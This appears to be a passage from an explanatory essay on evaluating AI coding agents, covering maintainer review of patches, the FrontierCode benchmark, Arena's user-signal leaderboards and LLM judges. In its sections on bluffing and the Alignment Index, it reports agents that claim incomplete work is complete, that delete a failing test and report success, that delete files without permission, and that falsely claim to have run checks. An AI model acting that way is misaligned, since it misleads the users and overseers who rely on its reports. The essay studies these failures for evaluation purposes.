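On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than the share of patches that maintainers accepted, or 24.2 points higher after the adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

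The baseline comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error bars do not include its uncertainty. A 95% interval for the baseline runs from about 55% to 81%. The gap would be about 16 points at the low end and 30 at the high end, so either way, passing the tests overstates how often these agents' work was mergeable.

### Why maintainers turned patches down

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others for more serious faults that the tests had missed, because the patch broke other code or did not resolve the issue.

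The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without resolving the issue. Claude Opus 4 did little better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on acceptance, but many more of its failures were only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality.

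GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced nearly equal numbers of patches that passed the tests (61, 60 and 63), but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

### Whether the gap is growing

Test scores rose faster than maintainers' acceptance, which would mean that benchmarks are becoming more misleading over time. But the evidence is weak, as the differences between projects show. In the last column, a positive number means that test scores rose faster, and the standard error is in brackets:

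| Issues | Gap in points, after adjustment | Difference in yearly progress, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All three projects | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 | 23.7 (10.5) |

The overall difference in progress is less than twice its standard error. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap itself appears in every project, so it is much better established than the trend.

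The gap for pytest is more than twice the gap for scikit-learn, but one person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the difference could reflect that reviewer's strictness rather than higher standards at pytest. Each scikit-learn patch also went to only one of the two maintainers, so the study's data can't be used to calculate a kappa for how often maintainers agree.

METR also expressed the gap in terms of task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when its work is judged by the tests, but on tasks of about 8 minutes when it is judged by maintainers. These estimates are less stable than the acceptance rates because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks.

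Each agent in the study had one attempt and could not respond to the review, while a human contributor usually revises a pull request after comments. The Decoder, a news site about AI, therefore overstated the result when it reported that project maintainers "would never" merge about half of the solutions that passed the tests. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and doesn't claim that agents are unable to write mergeable code. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current agents.

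### FrontierCode

Maintainers cannot read every patch from every new model. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, gets around this by having them write down in advance what they would require. As Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe it, more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 open-source projects and spent over 40 hours on each. The agent gets a short description of the task and the project's guidelines, much as a new contributor would. An automated system then checks the patch in several ways:

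| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Run hidden tests on it |
| Does it break anything or ignore formatting rules? | Run the project's own build and style commands |
| Do the agent's own tests detect the problem? | Run them on the unfixed code, where they should fail |
| Does it change only what it needs to? | Limit the files and the number of lines it may change |
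| Does the code fit the project? | Ask a judge model whether it meets a written criterion |

Running the agent's tests on the unfixed code shows which ones fail to detect the bug. In the calendar example, a test that adds an appointment on 1 March passes both before and after the fix, so it doesn't detect the bug. A test for 29 February fails on the old code, as it should. Failing on the old code doesn't prove that a test is good, because a test with a typo would fail there too.

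FrontierCode also has a remedy for narrow tests. If an agent gives a function a different name from the one in the hidden tests, a language model can edit the tests or the program to make the names match before the tests run. A patch for the Pylint issue would no longer fail just because its author had not guessed the name `get_annotation`. The risk is that the language model's edits also hide a real fault.

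Each task's author looks for weaknesses in the criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to make sure that the criteria accept it. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives (bad patches that pass) than on SWE-Bench Pro. Elsewhere in their announcement, the 81% refers to both false positives and false negatives (good patches that fail), so it is unclear how much of the improvement applies to false negatives.

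### Blockers and the zero score

The maintainer labels each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers cover faults that would stop a merge, such as a wrong result or a change to unrelated files. Non-blockers cover qualities like readability, where a maintainer might comment on a problem but still merge the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

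Suppose two blockers are worth 3 points each, and three non-blockers are worth 2, 1 and 1. A patch that misses only the 2-point non-blocker scores 8 out of 10. A patch that misses only one blocker scores 0, although an ordinary rubric would give it 7.

Each model attempts every task five times at each level of reasoning effort, and the leaderboard shows its average score at its best level. A patch that passes every blocker can still score less than 100%, so the share of patches that pass is always at least as high as the average score. The score can therefore understate how many patches maintainers would merge. For example, if a model scores 45% and its passing patches average 90%, half of its patches passed.

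At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. The launch results cover only models, with no baseline like METR's, so it's hard to say how a competent human contributor would do under the same rules.

### Two patches with the same output

Lu and colleagues give an example of a blocker unrelated to the program's current behavior. In jsonschema, a C++ project with warnings scattered through its code, the agent has to write one function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the text to standard error, the channel for error messages. It then has to use this function for all the project's warnings.

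Some warnings run over several lines. With an invented message, the version that the maintainer wanted looks like this:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it only for testing.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote something like this instead:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only for testing.\n";
```

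`std::cerr` is C++'s name for standard error, so both versions print the same text to the same place, but only the first satisfies the blocker.

A maintainer could reject the second version because the request was to "encapsulate all warning logs", and half of this warning is still outside the function. A project puts all its warnings behind one function so that it can later change how they work in one place. If the maintainer changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of this warning will go to the file, but the second will still appear on the screen.

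However, the request also describes the places to change as messages that begin with "warning:", and the second line has no such prefix, so an agent could follow that description exactly and still fail. The future change may never happen, and in an ordinary review the maintainer could ask for the correction in one sentence.

Rejecting the patch is reasonable, because the problem is easier to fix now than to discover after the function changes. But the zero is harder to defend as a measure of the patch's usefulness, because a patch that doesn't compile would get the same score. Another maintainer might not have treated this criterion as a blocker. METR's reviewers turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so these decisions probably vary a good deal.

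### Version 2.0 and thoroughness

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revision that also gives a score of zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use, such as looking up a source that contains the solution. METR had the same problem in 2025, when its agent found some of the human fixes on GitHub and the researchers had to exclude those runs.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) made larger changes to the benchmark. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. It also draws on 55% more projects, has 43% more blockers and puts more emphasis on what Cognition calls thoroughness. Thoroughness criteria test for requirements that the request doesn't state but that an agent could infer from it and the existing code.

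One example is fixing every instance of a bug. Suppose the calendar issue is about a crash when someone adds an appointment on 29 February, but the code for moving an appointment contains the same mistake. A patch that fixes only the code for adding appointments resolves the issue as written, but the program will still crash when someone moves an appointment to that date. A careful programmer would search for other places with the same mistake.

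These criteria resemble the wide tests that OpenAI criticised, since both penalise an agent for not doing something nobody asked for. They differ in whether the agent could have inferred the requirement. An agent can find a second copy of a faulty line in the code, but nothing in the SymPy issue pointed to the other two bugs. Many cases will be less clear, and someone has to decide what a reasonable contributor would have noticed. Thoroughness can also conflict with the limits on scope, because an agent that looks for related bugs will change more files, so the maintainer has to set those limits widely enough to allow it.

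Scores fell for every model that Cognition compared:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

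The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 11 points to 28. The tasks, the criteria and the amount of code changed at the same time, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the drop came from thoroughness.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in Anthropic's launch comparison (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%, but it ran at medium effort, while Fable ran at its second-highest setting. At its highest setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did at its second-highest. At a cheaper setting, it cost $6.72 per task and scored nearly as high as Opus 5.5 did at its highest setting, which cost $12.82 per task.

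### Whose standard it is

Maintainers decide what to merge by their own project's standards, which vary. A library that thousands of companies depend on needs documentation that a weekend project can do without. FrontierCode lets each maintainer define what counts as mergeable, but its leaderboard then averages scores based on dozens of different standards. A company choosing an agent would learn more from trying several agents on its own past issues, with criteria written by the people who review its code.

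Standards may also change as agents write and review more of the code. METR suggested in 2025 that documentation and formatting might matter less to agents, which can remember more and work faster than people. It thought this somewhat unlikely, because such qualities generally become more useful as a project grows. If standards do change, evaluators will have to choose between keeping criteria that maintainers no longer care about and revising them, which would make old and new scores hard to compare.

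FrontierCode may be stricter than ordinary practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. Cognition says that its reviews often found subtle edge cases in the merged code, and in one case an agent found a security vulnerability. Correcting these faults improves the reference, but a patch as good as the one the project merged might then fail.

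### Private tasks and a company that ranks itself

Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training, and the experience with SWE-bench Verified is a good reason to do so. But OpenAI could find the faulty tests in that benchmark only because the problems and tests were public, and outsiders cannot examine most of FrontierCode this way. Lu and colleagues say that all model developers may use the evaluation, which lets a developer confirm its own score but not judge whether the blockers are fair. Epoch AI also lists the scores, but it takes them from Cognition. An audit by outside engineers under a confidentiality agreement would answer much of this objection without releasing the tasks.

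Secrecy matters more here because Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and ranks its own model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) promoted the new model as 64% cheaper than Claude Fable 5.1 and within one point of it, at 50.0% on version 1.1. A company that makes both the test and the model may unintentionally favour its own idea of good code.

The version 2.0 results are some evidence that Cognition did not rig its benchmark. SWE-2's score fell to 23.9%, moving it from third to sixth among the eight models in the table, and Cognition published the drop. A company rigging its benchmark would be unlikely to choose that outcome. The benefit of Cognition's training also carried over to the new tasks. SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and it led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0. This counts against the objection that SWE-2's score fell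 because it had been trained too closely on tasks like those in version 1.1.

SWE-2 also scored much lower than Fable 5.1 on another hard benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4 (27.3% against 55.8%). Its drop on FrontierCode 2.0 therefore looks more like weakness on difficult work than a sign that the earlier version of FrontierCode had favoured it. The criteria could still have a subtler bias in how they define good code, and only outside review could test for that.

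### A yes or no

Because a merge decision is binary, two agents may both have half their patches accepted even if one agent's rejected patches need a single line changed and the other's need rewriting. FrontierCode's scores vary among patches that pass, but every rejected patch gets zero.

A yes-or-no decision on merging sets a minimum standard, which a pairwise vote does not. It leaves out how close a rejected patch came, but evaluators can collect that too. METR asked its maintainers how far each patch had come towards being mergeable and counted any patch they put above 80% as a success. The gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments stayed about the same, so near misses do not explain most of it.

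METR also suggests a future study comparing how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch. On that measure, an agent that needs one comment to fix a blocking problem in its first attempt would do much better than one that needs an hour of a maintainer's help.

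## Judging long agent sessions by what users do

A maintainer usually sees a patch after the agent has finished it, but the person who asked for the work may have spent hours correcting the agent along the way. Arena's Agent Mode gives a model a workspace, web search and a command line. Arena describes a 162-turn session in which a user repaired the autopilot of a simulated underwater vehicle and the agent used its tools 494 times. The record of such a session shows when the user complained, what the agent did about it and whether the user accepted the result. Arena now uses these records to rank agents instead of asking people to vote between two agents.

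### Why side-by-side votes become impractical

Arena's chat voting works because a reply takes seconds to produce and little time to read. Agents can be much slower and more expensive. According to Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), the median coding task in November took Claude Fable 5.2 an hour and cost $33.11, while Claude Opus 5.5 took 26 minutes and cost $8.60, both at their maximum settings. Getting one vote from a typical comparison between them would therefore take an hour and cost about $42.

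Comparing two agents also gets harder when the user has to correct them. Suppose two agents are each building a booking website for the same user. One puts the dates in the wrong format and the other leaves out the confirmation email, so the user has to send them different messages. After ten rounds the user is managing two projects, and the vote depends partly on how well the user guided each agent. The user also has two programs to check, and in one week before June 2026, agents on Arena wrote roughly 1,000 lines of code per coding session.

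Even when users vote carefully at the end of a session, evaluators can't easily tell which behaviour made them prefer one agent. Arena points out that the vote may reflect an early decision or an intermediate result.

### Running two agents in matched environments

Paired comparison can still work for shorter tasks. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., ICLR 2026) compared agents that operate a desktop computer. Its platform gives two anonymous agents the same task on cloud computers with the same setup, and the user chooses between the results. The tasks included ambiguous instructions, open-ended requests and work across several applications.

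In a study that collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents, some agents ranked in the opposite order from their ranking on fixed benchmarks. Voters mostly preferred the agent that did the task correctly. When two agents completed about the same amount, voters favoured the one that interacted better with them or corrected its own mistakes. The study also found errors that fixed benchmarks had missed, such as agents forgetting something from early in a long task.

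Twelve agents make 66 pairs, so there were about 33 votes per pair. A 50% win rate from 33 votes has a 95% interval of about 17 points either way. Pooling votes across opponents gives each agent about 367, which is enough to establish large reversals but not small ones.

In *CoArena*, Kovuru and Jannu (2026) propose a similar system, which their company runs. Two agents start at the same time on identical virtual machines, and a judge later watches replays of both without knowing which agent is which. The judge can choose one, call a tie, reject both or abstain.

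Running each task on a pair of machines requires many more machines as tasks get longer. In an example with invented figures, users submit 12 tasks an hour, each takes 6.8 minutes and the site has four pairs of machines, which are busy 34% of the time. If each task took an hour, an average of 12 pairs would be needed at once, so four pairs could not keep up. Both runs of a task also finish before anyone judges them, so the comparison leaves out the corrections that make up much of a long session.

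### Random assignment in Agent Arena

On 4 June 2026, Arena introduced Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on sessions with one agent at a time. The site chooses a model at random when a session starts and does not reveal its name, even after the user gives feedback. Users ran 128,244 sessions containing 160,480 tasks in one week.

Random assignment is essential because users would otherwise choose models to suit their tasks. If they took their hardest bugs to the strongest model, that model might fail more often than a weak one used only to format documents. With random assignment, every model gets a similar mix of easy and hard tasks, and of patient and impatient users. Any differences in average outcomes are then due to the model or to chance.

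For each signal, such as whether the user approved the work, a model's score is its treatment effect:

τ_t = E_Q[Y | T = t] − E_Q[Y].

Y is the outcome of a session, T is the model that ran it and t is the model being scored. Q is the baseline mix, normally an equal share of sessions for every model. The formula gives the expected outcome with model t minus the expected outcome under the baseline mix.

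The site does not have to give every model the same number of sessions, because it can correct for this with weights. If it gives a model a share p of the sessions and the baseline gives it a share q, each of that model's sessions counts q/p times. Suppose three models have these results:

| Model | Sessions | Weight of each session | Approved | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.56 | 70% | +10 points |
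| B | 300 | 1.11 | 60% | 0 |
| C | 100 | 3.33 | 50% | −10 points |

The unweighted approval rate is 65%, because A ran most of the sessions. The weighted rate is 60%, which is the baseline in the table. C's effect is the least certain of the three because it comes from only 100 sessions. Its 95% interval is about 7 points either way.

On the first leaderboard, GPT 5.5 at high effort led with +10.7% and Grok 4.3 came last with −25.1%. Like Arena's chat ratings, these scores are only relative. If a model D with 80% approval joined the example, the baseline would rise to 65% and A's score would fall from +10 to +5, although A had not changed. By 13 August, the leaderboard had grown from 18 models to 49 (Arena, 2026), and GPT 5.5 at high effort had fallen to +7.7%. Stronger competitors may explain some of that drop, but Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, so changes in users and tasks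 may have contributed.

Arena may switch to another model partway through a session if a response is likely to fail and leave the session unusable, which slightly weakens the experiment. Counting the whole session toward the first model would give it credit for work that another model rescued, while dropping the session would hide a failure. The size of the effect depends on how often Arena switches models and how it counts the switches.

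The scores also reflect how models perform inside Arena's own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Arena plans to randomise parts of the harness too, and the same formula could then estimate the effect of changing the instructions, for example.

### The signals

The first version averaged five signals, and in November 2026 Arena reduced them to four:

| Signal in June | What counted | Change in November |
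|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | Renamed Task Completion |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether explicit praise outnumbered explicit complaints during a task | Kept |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's attempt to carry out a correction | Judged on the very next response, which succeeds if the user accepts it, builds on it or redirects the agent |
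| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after causing an error on the command line, with a penalty for giving up | Renamed Bash Reliability |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that does not exist | Removed |

Bash is a program for running typed commands. Arena's help page defines Bash Reliability in two ways. The first counts the commands that fail because of the agent's mistake, and the second counts the retries needed after such a failure. The two definitions could rank agents differently. An agent that often mistypes a command but fixes it at once would do badly on the first and well on the second.

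The four remaining signals have equal weight. Three depend on users' reactions, which now make up 75% of the index, up from 60% when there were five signals. Arena also changed the scale from percentages to index points. By 22 November the Coding Index covered 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models, with Claude Fable 5.2 first at 1,487 points.

### What random assignment cannot fix

Randomly assigning models to users balances the groups, so it can measure a model's effect on approval. But it doesn't help users notice errors they would otherwise miss, so a model that makes more of those errors can still keep a high approval score.

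Missing feedback can bias a comparison between models even when users are assigned to them at random, because each model's behaviour affects which users leave feedback. Suppose models A and B each satisfy users on 60% of tasks, and satisfied users click "approve" 30% of the time. If dissatisfied users of A click "disapprove" 10% of the time, A's approval rate among tasks with a click is 82%. If B's failures are so tedious that only 5% of its dissatisfied users click before leaving, B's approval rate is 90%. Agent Mode asks for feedback when a task is complete, which should reduce the problem, though some users will have left by then.

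The same difficulty affects steerability, because the signal covers only sessions in which the user corrected the agent. A careless agent might need 100 corrections, mostly simple ones, and carry out 85 successfully. A careful agent doing the same work might need only 10, all difficult, and get five right. The careless agent would score 85% to the careful agent's 50%, even though it left 15 problems unsolved instead of five.

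An agent may also accept a bad correction. Arena found that corrected agents sounded firm 26% of the time but declined to make the change only 2.7% of the time and argued that the user was wrong only 1.4% of the time, a pattern it calls "bluster". If a user insists on deleting a security check, an agent that objects briefly and then deletes it will probably score higher on steerability than one that refuses.

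Praise has a similar weakness, because people like to hear that things are going well. An agent that says "everything works" may be thanked when a more candid agent that lists two untested features is not. Drawing feedback from what users write instead of what they click includes people who never press a button, but it doesn't make them better informed.

### Equal weights are a choice

Averaging four signals equally counts a given gain in praise as much as the same gain in task completion. Arena has to choose some weights, and equal ones are simple and easy to explain, but the choice of weights can determine the ranking.

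In the November Coding Index, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first on Task Completion with 1,346 points and Fable 5.2 came second with 1,338, both at maximum effort. Overall, Fable led Sonnet by 158 points. If the index is a plain average of the signal scores, Fable's lead on the other three signals must have averaged about 213 points. Someone who wants pleasant collaboration and few failed commands therefore has a good reason to choose Fable. If all that matters is that users confirm the work is done, the two are nearly tied, and Sonnet costs $8.38 per task instead of $33.11.

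Publishing the signals separately, as Arena does, lets readers choose their own weights, but no weighting can account for a quality that none of the signals measures.

### When an agent bluffs

The most serious problem for this method appears in Arena's own data. When users explicitly asked for several things at once, agents covered every part 58% of the time, left a part incomplete 34%, and dropped one without saying so 8%. Arena calls it "bluffing" when an agent presents incomplete work as complete although it could have pointed out what was missing.

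Suppose two agents each finish 70 of 100 tasks. The first admits all 30 failures. The second admits 20 but claims the other 10 tasks succeeded, and its users believe it. If every user approves the tasks they think succeeded, the first agent gets 70 approvals and the second gets 80. The second agent's users may also praise it more and have fewer reasons to correct it. A maintainer reviewing the same work might notice what was missing, but many of Arena's users can't check.

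Small differences in bluffing could change the top of the leaderboard. In August, Claude Opus 5 led Claude Fable 5 by 0.18 points, with both at high effort. The score is the average of five equally weighted signals, so a bluffing habit that added two points to approval alone would raise it by 0.4 points.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that models oversell their work mainly on larger tasks and tasks that a program cannot easily check. If so, users' approval is least reliable as evidence of quality in long sessions.

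Independent evidence suggests that the most serious cases are uncommon but do occur. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined about 8,600 coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In one session, an agent had to convert a project's tests to a new format. It could not get one test to pass, so it deleted the test and reported the conversion as finished, with a green tick.

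Transluce used a judge model to search the sessions. Claude Fable drafted a rubric from a description and examples, and the researchers revised it by hand. The test in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* is whether a user who read only the agent's messages would be misled when the agent's logs or reasoning contained the truth. Examples include reporting that something works without checking it, leaving out errors and claiming work the agent did not do. The judge marked a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences.

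Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, but in only 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions, so the rate depends heavily on who is using the agents and for what. Models were not randomly assigned in either collection, so Zhang warns against using the results to compare models. Both rates are much lower than Arena's 8%, but Arena counted dropped parts of requests, including trivial ones, while Transluce counted only severe cases.

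### The Arena Alignment Index

Arena's random assignment makes that comparison possible. On 8 October 2026, Arena published the Arena Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across about 90,000 real agent sessions. It covers three kinds of failure:

- **Unauthorised action:** the agent does something beyond the user's request or permissions, such as deleting files without permission.
- **False attribution:** the agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts. For example, it might say that the user had asked it to remove a test.
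- **Deceptive completion:** the agent claims that a task is complete when it is not.

Deceptive completion is close to what Arena had called bluffing. The index identifies failures from the session record, so a case can count even if the user clicked "approve". For instance, if an agent says it ran the tests, the list of commands should show whether it did. A claim to have read a report carefully is harder to check, because the record may show only that the agent opened the file.

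GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run.

With about 3,300 sessions per model, the index should be able to measure fairly rare failures. If a model fails in 2% of sessions, the estimate would be within about half a percentage point of that figure 95% of the time, with sampling error alone. Detection errors could matter more. If a detector catches 90% of those failures but also flags 1% of sound sessions, more than a third of its flags would be false, because sound sessions are so much more common. Differences between models might then partly reflect how often each model's style causes detection errors.

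Arena's help page defines the three failures but doesn't give the rules for detecting them or the detector's error rates. Because Arena releases only part of its data, outsiders cannot recheck most of the sessions. Independent reviewers could estimate how often the detector is wrong by auditing a random sample of sessions, with the users' consent.

The Alignment Index is also separate from the main agent index, so a model does not lose points on the main index when the detector catches it bluffing. A model can look quite different on the two indexes. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best on alignment in October, but its highest position on the November Coding Index was 13th.

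## Why human review is still needed

To find out how often Arena's detector of false completion claims is wrong, someone has to read a sample of the sessions. Any automatic judge needs a check of this kind, for reasons that form an argument in four steps:

1. For open-ended work, the standard is what competent people would endorse.
2. An automatic judge deserves trust only as far as someone has measured its match to that standard.
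3. A match measured on past models and tasks may fail on new ones.
4. Evaluators therefore need fresh human judgements when the models or tasks change.

People need to grade only a sample of the responses, and statistics can help decide how large that sample should be. The argument for human review doesn't assume that a person will judge any single response better than a model would.

### Whose endorsement counts

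*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) states that where there is no ground truth to check against, human judgement defines the correct label. One objection is that this would make flattery good, since people like it. To prevent that, the standard is what a competent, informed person would endorse. A tenant who approves of a letter with the wrong notice period, for example, would withdraw the approval on learning of the mistake. A vote is therefore evidence, and sometimes poor evidence, of what such a person would endorse.

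Even when outputs are judged by results rather than opinions, people have to decide which results count. For example, a cover letter that wins an interview by exaggerating the applicant's experience may lose them the job later, and people have to judge whether it is still a good letter.

The first step is weakest where competent people persistently disagree, because a judge then has no single standard to match. Omar and colleagues recommend testing a judge against people only when agreement among those people is at least 0.2 on a kappa-like scale.

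### GDPval

GDPval measures how closely a judge model agrees with experienced professionals when assessing realistic work. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours each. For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation ranked the work without labels showing who or what produced it. Each comparison took them over an hour on average. OpenAI also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons.

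Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the model's work won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it lost. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference in their scores, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and the grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time. The gap is larger than it looks because guessing would produce about 50% agreement when the two sides are evenly matched, which puts the experts 21 points above guessing and the grader 16 points above it.

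The grader matched experts less well on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because of self-preference. Experts also agreed with one another less about strong models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's. Both human and automatic judgments are therefore least reliable for the models people most want to evaluate. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert comparison and do not treat the grader as a full substitute. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automatic grading, some because the grader has no internet access.

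The experts' comparisons have weaknesses too. They were meant to be blind, but Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes called itself Grok, so an expert could have guessed which work came from a model. Results also varied by file type, with Claude Opus 4.1 winning 14% of comparisons on plain text and 48% on slides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Good layout may have swayed some experts, but the slide and plain-text tasks came from different occupations, so we can't tell from these figures how much layout mattered.

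In the original study by Patwardhan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the expert's. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had a reported score of 70.9% on the same benchmark. The public leaderboard has one score for wins alone and another for wins plus ties, as Epoch AI points out, so readers have to check which one a headline uses.

GDPval covers the sectors that contribute most to US output. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to build a general benchmark on shares of GDP, because they expect AI's early revenue to come from a few fields such as chip design and cybersecurity. Their benchmark leaves out government, real estate and insurance. This is a fair objection to the choice of tasks if the aim is to follow the most advanced uses of AI, but it doesn't affect whether expert comparison is a good way to grade the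 work.

### What a measured match covers

How often AI judges agree with people depends on how much judgement the task requires. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, applies GDPval's measure of agreement to pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether a computed value falls within a tolerance. People agreed with one another 99.8% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 96.2% of the time. That result doesn't show how well the same judge would choose between two business plans, which nobody has tested.

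How well an AI judge agrees with experts can depend on the form of the question. In *RECITE* (2026), ten experts checked GPT-4o's grades for revised eligibility criteria. On a scale from 0 to 4, with partial credit for near misses, the weighted kappa between the experts and GPT-4o was 0.69, within the range for pairs of experts. On a yes-or-no verdict, kappa was 0.29, with a standard deviation almost as large, so the true agreement may be much higher or lower. Validating this judge on the scale therefore doesn't establish that it would agree with experts when used to pass or fail work.

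A judge model can also rank work much as people do but score it too generously. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a judge model's scores correlated with human graders' at 0.54, close to the correlation among the graders themselves, but averaged 6.4 percentage points higher. If the judge is equally lenient toward every model, comparisons between models are unaffected, but the leniency still matters when work has to reach a pass mark.

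High agreement does not rule out bias either, since the errors may all favour one model. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that is right on 85% of cases can still rank two models in the wrong order when they are almost 30 points apart. Real judges may be far from this worst case, but we can't tell from the agreement rate alone.

The second step of the argument needs qualifying, because evaluators can have indirect grounds for trusting a judge. If a judge does well on questions with known answers, as in Remeli and Hardt's experiments, that is some reason to expect sensible verdicts on other tasks, though a weaker one the more those tasks differ from the original questions. Even so, most evaluations treat the judge's verdicts as true or apply a rule-of-thumb correction, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*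 (2026).

### When models or tasks change

A judge's scores can become misleading when the models it grades become more accurate than the judge. Suppose a judge marks answers to 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, which are right on 80. Model A is right on those 80 and 5 more, and model B is right on the same 80 and 10 more. A differs from the judge on 5 questions and B on 10, so the judge gives A 95% and B 90%. B is more accurate but scores lower, because it loses a point on each question where it is right and the judge is wrong.

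Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when a judge grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and the models it grades answer correctly every question the judge gets right. In a test with real models, where Llama 3 70B labelled the answers of the ten best models on MMLU, their order changed a good deal but did not fully reverse. The example also applies less directly to cover letters, because a judge doesn't grade them by checking whether they match its own.

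Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judges on answers from older, weaker models to pick the correct one of two answers to a maths problem, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger models. They trained three models in three ways, and all nine resulting judges did worse on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of that drop could be because stronger models make subtler mistakes. But training on the newer answers improved every judge, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so part of the problem was that the judges were out of date.

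These were small, specially trained judges working on questions with checkable answers. A large general-purpose judge may be better at judging newer models' outputs, but its training also predates the newest models.

Language models can agree with people on one research question and disagree on another, even when rating the same work. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) compared teams that had AI help at different stages of a creative task. Human raters and a panel of ten language models scored every proposal with the same rubric. Both sets of ratings showed that AI help improved the work, and their scores for the teams correlated at 0.61. But the timing of the help had an effect of 0.59 standard deviations on the human ratings and almost none on the models' ratings (−0.08). Part of this difference arose because people marked teams down more than the models did for submitting extra proposals. An organisation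 that had checked the models only on whether AI helps would have trusted them, then wrongly concluded that timing made no difference to how people valued the work.

### Correcting a judge with a few human verdicts

Fresh human judgements do not have to replace the judge's. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* uses them to correct the judge instead, through prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels:

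corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set + (people's rate − judge's rate on the small set).

Suppose a judge picks a model's reply in 60% of 5,000 pairs. On 200 other pairs, people pick that model's reply 52% of the time and the judge picks it 61% of the time. The judge overstates the win rate by 9 points on those 200 pairs, so the corrected win rate is 60 + (52 − 61) = 51%.

The correction removes the judge's bias on average, provided that the 200 pairs are a random sample of the same kind as the 5,000. Whether it also makes the estimate more precise depends on how often the judge and people agree on individual pairs. The variance, which measures how much the estimate would change from one sample to another, is

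Var(judge) / N + Var(judge − person) / n,

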